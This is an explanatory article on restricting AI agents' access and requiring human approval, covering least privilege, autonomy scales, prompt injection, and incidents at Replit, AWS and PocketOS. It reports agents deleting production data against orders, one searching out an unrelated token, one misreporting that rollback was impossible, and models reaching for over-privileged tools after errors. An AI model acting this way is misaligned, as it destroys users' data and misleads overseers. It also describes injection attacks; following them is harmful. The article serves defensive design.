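# Limiting what AI agents can access and decide, and who must approve their actions

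## What it means to limit an agent's access and decisions

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal someone has set. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. An organisation that deploys an agent must decide which data and systems it can reach, what it may do with them without approval, and who must approve its other actions. Regulators also influence these decisions in finance, health care and some other fields.

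Most current agents are built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. A developer lets the model act by wrapping it in a program that offers it a list of tools, such as ones for searching a mailbox, reading a database or sending a payment. The model receives a goal and this list, then writes a request in a fixed format, naming one tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next request or stops. A tool that touches another system usually needs a credential, meaning a password, key or digital token that shows whose account the request comes under. The other system checks the credential, but not why the request was made or whether anyone wanted it.

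This matters less with ordinary software, because a payroll program makes only the requests its programmers wrote. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, call an agent "a subject that writes its own program". The user states a goal, and the agent chooses the tools, their order, the details and any helper agents. Each choice uses somebody's access rights, and the user sees almost none of these choices.

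### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is the extent to which it decides for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Both terms come from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator.

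An office agent at a small firm has a wide action-space but little autonomy if it can send mail from a manager's account, edit any shared file and order supplies on the company card, but must get the manager's approval for each step. The firm could instead give the same agent, running the same model, a single tool that moves bookings among six meeting rooms, and let it settle clashes all day without approval. The agent would then have wide autonomy within a tiny action-space. This second version can annoy people, but the first can do real harm if the manager carelessly approves even one step.

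Other writers make the same distinction in different terms. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish "agency" from autonomy, and give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background. The World Economic Forum (2025) uses the term "authority", and rates a robot vacuum cleaner low on authority and medium on autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop.

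A data access limit is a system-enforced rule about which data an agent can read, change or send. An agent's decision scope is the set of decisions it may carry out without a person's approval.

### Least privilege, and which actions are dangerous

The standard rule for setting an agent's action-space is least privilege, which is half a century older than the agents it now applies to. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) included it among eight design principles for computers that many people share. Under this rule, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. The rule also shortens the investigation when someone misuses a privilege, since fewer programs hold it.

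A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to start from no access and list what is permitted. People soon complain when a missing permission blocks something legitimate, but they may not notice when a missing prohibition lets through something that should have been blocked.

Applying least privilege requires knowing in advance what a job needs, but what an agent needs depends on a plan it has not yet made. Wei and Xiong give the example of an agent that has to produce a report and could either draft it on the company's own machines or send the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the outside service would satisfy least privilege, yet they would expose data that the local plan never exposes. The organisation therefore has to rule out some plans before it can say what the minimum is. Permissions are also coarse, since a permission to send mail does not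 specify which mail.

The most common distinction is between read access, which lets an agent look at a record, and write access, which lets it change the record. An agent with read-only access cannot alter a confidential file, but it can leak the file if it has some way to send text out, and revoking its access afterwards does not undo the leak.

It is useful to classify actions that change something by whether anyone can undo them. Someone can move a calendar entry back in seconds, but can't take back a payment to a stranger's account or an email to a customer. Reversibility depends as much on the circumstances as on the action. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists that the agent cannot also delete, and correcting a stock figure is reversible only until the figure triggers an order.

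### Approval before the act and review after it

An approval checkpoint is a point in a task where the agent must stop until a named person or role approves the next action. In after-the-fact review, people check actions the agent has already taken, either all of them or a sample. Review costs less and doesn't delay the agent's work, but it suits actions that someone can still reverse or whose cost the organisation can bear, while actions that are both irreversible and expensive need a checkpoint.

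Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box, is better than a lock that needs one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. A checkpoint applies the same principle by giving one key to the agent and the other to a person. It fails if the agent can use both keys, for example by pressing the approve button in a browser it controls where the manager is logged in.

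How much a person does between these extremes varies. Feng and colleagues set out the most widely borrowed scale, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Each of its five levels is named for the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs. The agent acts on request, and carries out its own suggestions only once the user approves them. |
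| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the tasks. The user can edit the plan or take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks for advice and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or reaches an action that needs sign-off. |
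| 5 | Observer | The agent asks for nothing. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch. |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and traces them to an older scale, Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. It also compares them with the levels of driving automation used for cars. The same number can mean different things on different scales. At level 3 above, the agent consults its user, while at level A3 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), it executes consequential actions on its own within set bounds. On one of the scales collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), level 3 is an equal collaboration.

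Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. That seems right, and it is why a regulator can ask for a particular level of autonomy. But their proposed test would partly measure capability. Evaluators would run the agent without help, add help round by round until it succeeds, and assign a level based on how much help it needed. An agent designed to run alone would therefore get a low level if it were bad at its task.

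The scale also doesn't specify who the approver is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the request, which can be another AI agent. A company that sets an agent at level 4 and wants its finance manager to sign off payments therefore has to specify that separately. The level doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the requests carefully, either. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something risky after one simple approval is about as risky as an agent that needs none. People who get too many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

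### An invoice-paying agent

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a handbook for companies, sorts an agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and calls for a named approver for every action with serious consequences. The table applies these categories to an imaginary company whose agent pays suppliers.

| Limit | What it covers | Who checks, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
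| Data it can read | Invoices in one mailbox, purchase orders, delivery notes and the supplier register. No payroll and no other mail. | The IT department reviews the permissions every quarter. |
| Actions it may take alone | Match invoices to orders, flag duplicates, draft payments. Pay up to £500 to a registered supplier when invoice and order agree, within £5,000 per working day. | An accounts clerk reviews the week's payments every Friday. |
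| Actions needing sign-off | Any larger payment, any payment where invoice and order disagree, and the first payment to a new supplier. | The finance manager, before the money moves. |
| Forbidden actions | Add a supplier, change a supplier's bank details, delete records, raise its own limits. | Nobody can approve these through the agent. The systems refuse the request. |

The daily cap prevents an agent from getting around the per-payment limit by, for example, settling a £2,000 invoice in four payments of £500. The cap should apply to the bank account rather than to the agent because, as Wei and Xiong observe, two agents that may each make one purchase will make two in total. The company remains answerable for every row, including the payments the agent makes alone.

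### Trust frameworks and the force of rules

So far one organisation has set all the limits. But the invoice agent sends money through a bank and writes to suppliers, who may run agents of their own. It acts under delegated authority, which is power granted to it to act for a person or organisation within stated limits. The bank has to know that this authority is real and what its limits are.

A trust framework is a published set of rules under which parties accept an agent's or organisation's identity, authority and actions. For example, a shop accepts a payment card from a bank it has never dealt with because both have joined the same scheme, whose rules set out how to check the card and who bears a loss. The World Economic Forum notes that existing login and access systems can serve this purpose for agents inside one company, and that the platform's rules can do so on a shared platform.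 There is no settled approach across platforms with no central authority, such as when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent work under different approval rules. The Forum suggests an "agent passport", a machine-readable proof of identity and authorisation. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates, and that the certificate be renewed whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change.

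Rules about agents also differ in how hard they bind:

- Guidance recommends, and an organisation can decline to follow it. On May 1, 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published advice on adopting agents carefully, together with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.
- A contract binds those who signed it. Trust frameworks mostly get their force this way: members agree to the rules and can lose their membership.
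- A technical standard fixes how systems connect. OAuth, for example, lets one service grant another limited access, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools. A program that ignores the standard may fail to connect, but no one has a duty to use it unless a contract or a law says so.
- Binding law applies whether or not anyone agreed to it, and a regulator or court can enforce it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, belongs here.

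Adopting a standard does not prove that a limit works. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents over the internet. About 41% exposed their tools without checking who was asking, and each of the 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw in its checks.

### Why instructions to the model are not enough

The company should tell the model never to pay an unregistered supplier, but the model may not always comply, because it reads text written by outsiders alongside its instructions. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) describes how malicious instructions in emails, documents or web pages can steer an agent, an attack called prompt injection. For example, an attacker could add a line to an invoice claiming that the supplier has changed banks and the register needs updating. A model might act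 on it, but the agent in the table still could not make the change, because its credential does not permit it. Wei and Xiong cite research arguing that agents may always fall for some injections, and conclude that the defence must be built into the agent's permissions.

An ambiguous instruction can be enough for things to go wrong, even without an attacker. Joint guidance from CISA and its partners, as quoted by the software vendor TinyFish, tells organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. According to TechInformed, the guidance treats excessive privileges and bad behaviour as separate risks. Companies with many agents have a further reason to limit permissions. Their agents often share one underlying model, so a single weakness in it can affect all of them at once, whereas permissions are set separately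 for each deployment. Permissions are also easier to test than written instructions. An auditor can attempt a forbidden payment and see the bank's system refuse it, but an agent that has followed a written instruction a hundred times may still break it the next time.

Wei and Xiong go further and claim that authorisation, not the model's alignment, controls an agent. They have specified their system but not yet measured it in operation, and the invoice case suggests the claim is too strong. An agent can stay within its permissions and still pay a registered supplier £480, against a genuine order, for goods that arrived broken. Only the model's judgement, or the clerk's on Friday, can catch that mistake. The permissions cap the loss at £5,000 per working day, so about £25,000 can leave the account without sign-off before the clerk looks.

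## Production systems damaged by coding agents, and how access limits are built

The invoice agent could lose at most £5,000 a day because its credential allowed no more. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer or in a cloud account, often hold credentials with no such cap. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, production systems went down or lost data while a coding agent was working on them. Production systems are the live ones that customers use, as opposed to the development or staging copies where engineers test changes. Amazon disputes that its agent was to blame for one of the incidents.

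### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service whose agent builds apps from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been using it to build an app for nine days when the agent deleted the app's database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. Lemkin had called a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and his repeated instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent ran some queries that returned no results, then ran commands that destroyed the live data.

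The app had a single database for both testing and live use, and the agent had direct access to it while building. Lemkin had assumed there were two databases. The freeze was the only safeguard, but it was just an instruction in the conversation, and Replit offered no way to enforce it.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, and he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also described the agent as admitting that it had panicked and ignored orders. That admission is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates an account of its own actions the same way it generates any other text, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback.

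Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them, and separate databases for development and production. The Stack quotes him as saying that the separation would prevent such a deletion "categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags the ones that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so preventing data loss partly depends on the user's decision. If someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, publishing drops the data in it. Some older apps kept sharing one live database with their copies until Replit shut those databases down on June 8,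 2026.

### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

In the Financial Times story *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) described a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to explore their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

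Kiro was working with an engineer's permissions. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever was operating them (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). A second person would normally have to approve such a change, but nobody did. Amazon told the newspaper that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

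Amazon then published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named bundle of permissions). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they make mistakes more common. The Financial Times counted at least two outages. Amazon first replied that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false".

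The two accounts are mostly compatible. In both, an engineer's role had overly broad permissions. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment, but its rebuttal doesn't mention the decision to delete and recreate it, which an engineer might never have made. Outsiders can't settle the point because Amazon's review of the incident is internal. The disagreement matters fairly little for designing limits, because the main safeguard Amazon names, mandatory peer review for production access, helps whichever account is right.

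Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of later incidents, but that the reference no longer appeared by the time of the meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday, April 24. The company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. This required an access token, so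 the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

The volume's backups also appeared to be gone, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, as drivers arrived to collect their cars, he helped the rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

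Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control, but Railway disagrees. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which describes four kinds of token: for a whole account, for one workspace, for one project (or one environment within it), and for outside apps with permissions that the user grants individually. Crane's token was the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made that kind the easiest to choose. Crane is still partly right, because Abdelwahab describes the first three kinds by the part of the account they reach, not by the operations they permit. None of them seems to have let a user create a token that could only change domains in the production environment.

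There was no approval step either. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard could undo it within 48 hours, but a deletion through its API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. A week later, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer what each token can access.

### Limits on the credential

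A coding agent can usually run commands on the command line, so it can use any credential it finds on the machine. A developer may have given it a short list of approved tools, but the agent can do much more than that list suggests. The PocketOS agent needed only a credential in a text file and a standard program for sending web requests.

The first remedy is to give the agent its own identity. An agent that works under an engineer's login can do whatever the engineer can, and the logs record its actions as the engineer's. With separate accounts, Amazon could have let the engineer delete an environment without giving Kiro the same power. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), AWS had previewed per-agent identities for its customers by December 2, 2026, about a year after the interruption. Separate identities create work, because each one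 needs an owner who will notice when it is no longer needed. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites an estimate that software accounts and tokens already outnumber human users in companies by more than 80 to 1.

The agent's credential should also be narrow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store code in repositories. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. If the user logs in with a common older type of token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Researchers showed that an instruction planted in a public repository could steer such an assistant into publishing its user's private code. A token limited to reading the public repository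 would have prevented this. Excess permissions were normal long before agents. The paper cites a 2022 survey of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed.

Credentials should also expire quickly. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe just-in-time provisioning, which grants access when a task needs it and revokes it when the task ends. Under the stricter principle of zero standing privilege, an agent holds no credentials between tasks. Expiry could have invalidated the token in Crane's file long before the agent found it, but it can't stop an agent from deleting something in nine seconds with a live token.

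Read-only access is a good default because many jobs need little else. One of Amazon's Kiro teams uses an agent to diagnose faults in its own production service. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and that the team can put controls on the rest. Diagnosis is unusually well suited to read-only access, though, since an agent that writes software has to change files constantly.

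Test and production environments need separate credentials as well as separate data. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but the token also gave access to production. Replit's current design is better because the agent connects to the development database and cannot change the production one.

All these limits need to be enforced outside the model and the program that runs it. Crane's project rules forbade destructive commands, and Cursor advertised guardrails against them. A few months earlier, a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to reading. Railway also offers agents a dedicated MCP server with a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by calling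 the API directly.

### How often agents pick the stronger tool

A token that fits one task exactly is often too narrow for the next, so companies tend to give an agent several tools, some more powerful than others, and hope that it uses the least powerful one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models do this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three of the tools were ordinary and three had more power than the task required. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager, and could either use the normal personnel form or skip the checks by writing directly to the database.

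The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. The agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario against the model if it used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

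The models chose powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Similarly, the PocketOS agent turned to a stronger credential after one failed. A rate below 10% can still be dangerous for an agent that encounters errors every day, because a single bad choice can delete a database.

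Models may choose over-privileged tools partly because they can't easily tell how powerful a tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The notes cut the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes about response times in the same format had no such effect. On most models, the privilege notes alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to prefer minimal permissions helped further, and in the best case the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, almost half the tasks were either unfinished or completed with more power than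 they needed, so the notes are useful but can't replace a limit that blocks the request.

Yang and colleagues also reduced the problem substantially with extra training. Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models may do better.

### Why a list of permissions is not enough

An agent that always chose the weakest tool could still leak data. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' messages. The agent is allowed to read customer records and send email because it needs both to tell customers where their parcels are. One message contains a hidden instruction to collect customer records and send them to an outside address. The agent follows it, reading 300 records and sending one email. An access system that checks each request against a list of permissions approves all 301 requests, because each is of a kind the agent is allowed to make.

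Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do its job. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue for judging the path, which is the sequence of actions so far plus the next one the agent proposes. A program outside the agent records its past actions and checks each new one against that history.

For the shop, let *h* be the history of the current session and *C(h)* the set of customers whose records the agent has read in it. When the next action is an email to address *r*, the rule returns:

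- **allow**, if *C(h)* is empty or contains only the customer whose registered address is *r*;
- **ask**, if *C(h)* is not empty and *r* belongs to a partner on the shop's list, such as its courier;
- **deny**, in every other case.

| History | Next action | Permission list | Rule on history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No records read | Email a stranger the returns policy | Allow | Allow |
| Read Amira's record | Email Amira | Allow | Allow |
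| Read Amira's record | Email the courier | Allow | Ask |
| Read 300 records | Email an unknown address | Allow | Deny |
| Read Amira's record, then Ben's | Email Ben | Allow | Deny |

The program has to take addresses from the shop's own register, since an attacker can write anything in a message. The last row is a refusal because Amira's details are still in the text the model is working from and could end up in Ben's email, even though the agent has moved on to Ben's question. The shop can avoid this refusal by starting a new session for each customer, with none of the earlier text.

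Kaptein and colleagues generalise this idea with policies that take the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and return a probability that the action breaks a rule. A company could allow actions below one threshold, refuse those above a higher one and send the rest to a person. An ordinary permission list is a special case that ignores the earlier steps. The state of the organisation could include whether a code freeze is on. The commands of Lemkin's agent would then have had to pass a check for the freeze, rather than the agent only being told about it in capital letters.

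The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The approach works only if every action goes through the checking program. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent that can write code could write its own email function and bypass the checked one, so the program, not the agent's machine, should hold the credentials.

### Agents that act through other agents

One agent's history may not show the whole leak. Suppose the shop has a reporting agent that reads customer records and saves summaries in a shared folder, and a marketing agent that emails the folder's contents to partners. Neither agent breaks the rule above, because the first never sends an email and the second never opens a customer record.

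*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a composition problem, in which what an agent can bring about depends partly on the other agents it can influence. It also describes a gatekeeping problem, in which an agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for others. For example, a helpdesk agent may be unable to open the payroll system but able to add people to the group that can, which gives it more power over payroll than its own permissions suggest.

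Parisel proposes to look for such combinations before anything runs. His method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their combined reach is large enough. He measures reach by the distance between two actions in the organisation:

*d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)*

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Two actions on ordinary data in different divisions are 1/2 apart, and two in different teams of the same division are 1/8 apart. The company chooses a threshold, and any pair of agents that reaches it gets an arrow. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself, plus everything the agents along its arrows can do.

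The arrows show where to put a checkpoint or remove a permission, but they do not prove that a leak has occurred. The method can also miss a leak. For agents linked by a shared resource, Parisel compares only what the first can write with what the second can read. If the folder is the only resource the shop's two agents share, the distance is zero, and any positive threshold excludes the pair. If the agents could also message each other, the method would compare all of their permissions and give the pair a far higher score.

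### Grants for a task

Another approach is to grant an agent the effects that a task requires, instead of permission to use tools. Wei and Xiong propose that a grant should list what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change and how much it may spend. For Amira's message, the grant would let the agent read her order, send its delivery status to her registered address and mark the message as answered. It would allow no spending and would expire when the case closes. The hidden instruction would then fail the first time the agent tried to access somebody else's record. A customer's signed mandate for an agent's payment works on a similar principle.

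Wei and Xiong's reason is that restrictions get lost as a decision passes from one step to the next. A manager decides that the agent may send one summary to Alice. The IT department issues a credential that lets it send mail. The mail server checks that the credential is valid. Each step verifies something, but none enforces the manager's decision. In their model, the original restriction stays attached to the task. An agent that delegates part of the work can pass on no more authority than it has, and a shared spending limit holds because each agent must reserve money before using it.

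Someone still has to know what each tool does, check it again whenever its maker updates it, and write the access grants. A shop can reuse one grant template for thousands of delivery questions, but for a task like "fix the failing build", nobody knows at the start which files will need to change.

### What tight limits cost

Some of these limits, such as a 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final or a separate production database, barely reduce what the agent can do. Crane wanted Railway to also require a confirmation that no agent could complete by itself. That would have stopped the deletion, whereas a delay only lets someone undo it, and PocketOS would probably still have gone offline until the data was restored. But a compulsory confirmation would break the scripts that Railway's customers use to delete things automatically.

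Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do. The GitHub assistant with read access to one repository is safe, but it is useless as soon as the user asks it to fix something. Either it requests each extension of access, which invites approval fatigue, or the user gives it a broad token and it again has more access than it needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest letting the agent borrow extra access for a limited time from a budget. In their example, it can hold read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. Stronger access and repeated requests use the budget faster. An agent fixing a build would borrow read access to find the fault and write access only to fix it. They have illustrated the scheme with a small simulation but not tried it in practice, and they accept that too small a budget would make an agent useless.

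Rules on sequences can also block legitimate work. A simple version, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa take from Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", needs no list of customers or addresses. It forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside in one session. This would have stopped the theft of private code from GitHub, but it would also stop a developer's agent from moving private code to a public repository when the developer wants it there, unless the owner approves an exception. The rule is far too strict for the online shop, where every customer's message is untrusted, every order is private and every answer goes outside. The shop can use the finer rule because it knows which record belongs to which address. A general coding agent seldom has a comparable list to check against, so its owner will probably have to choose between the simple rule with frequent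 exceptions and a real risk of leaks.

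## Approval prompts in practice and what human sign-off catches

Strict access rules lead to requests for exceptions, which someone has to approve. How much safety this adds depends on how often the approver refuses bad requests. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because they ask for approval so often. Much of it is from Anthropic, whose Claude Code agent used to ask by default before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic sells the product and wants it to interrupt users less, so its figures call for some caution.

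### How often users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature launched in March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless. If one in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5%. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do read some of what it shows them. But a plan is easier to read than a command, and people may reject one because they want something built differently.

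Users' efforts to stop the prompts are a clearer sign of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python script, which is almost the same as letting it run anything.

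Experienced users also rely more on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

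That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Someone who approves each step has less need to interrupt, so interruptions could rise when people stop approving each step, even if they pay no more attention than before. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. And an interruption only helps if there is time for one; the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

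People were less involved in complex tasks. Among agents that other companies run through Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these percentages as upper bounds.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes using a sandbox to reduce approval prompts while still limiting what the agent can do. The operating system lets the agent write only to its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent runs commands freely inside those limits and asks for approval to go beyond them. This cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use, but the post doesn't give the number of users or compare the harm done with and without a sandbox. Data can also leak from a sandbox. Anthropic's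 *How we contain Claude across products* describes an outside report of a flaw in Cowork, its agent for office work. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Anthropic's own address was on the approved list.

### What reviewers catch

To measure how often people stop dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

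The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so a developer with a live database might check commands more carefully. The decline may also overstate fatigue, since the testers who got through 50 prompts could have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even if the catch rate were three times as high, more than half of the dangerous commands would still get through.

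People did better in an experiment that used plain-language prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on all 18 actions. A second group decided only on the ten that a model had escalated, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

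| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user, for every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the user | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The third group did worst because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. The group that saw every action approved only 40%. Perhaps people who had set rules felt already protected by them, but the experiment can't show this. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them were probably glad of the help.

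Reviewing finished work also has problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily noticed the failures but often missed the defects that passed, while feeling highly confident. They missed them because their own checks were too generic to reveal the problem, or because they misread evidence of it.

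*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With so few participants, the studies could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

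Developers' own accounts are more favourable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48% of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Those are the right requests to check, but the planted-command experiment suggests that people overestimate how careful they are.

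### Automation bias and approval fatigue

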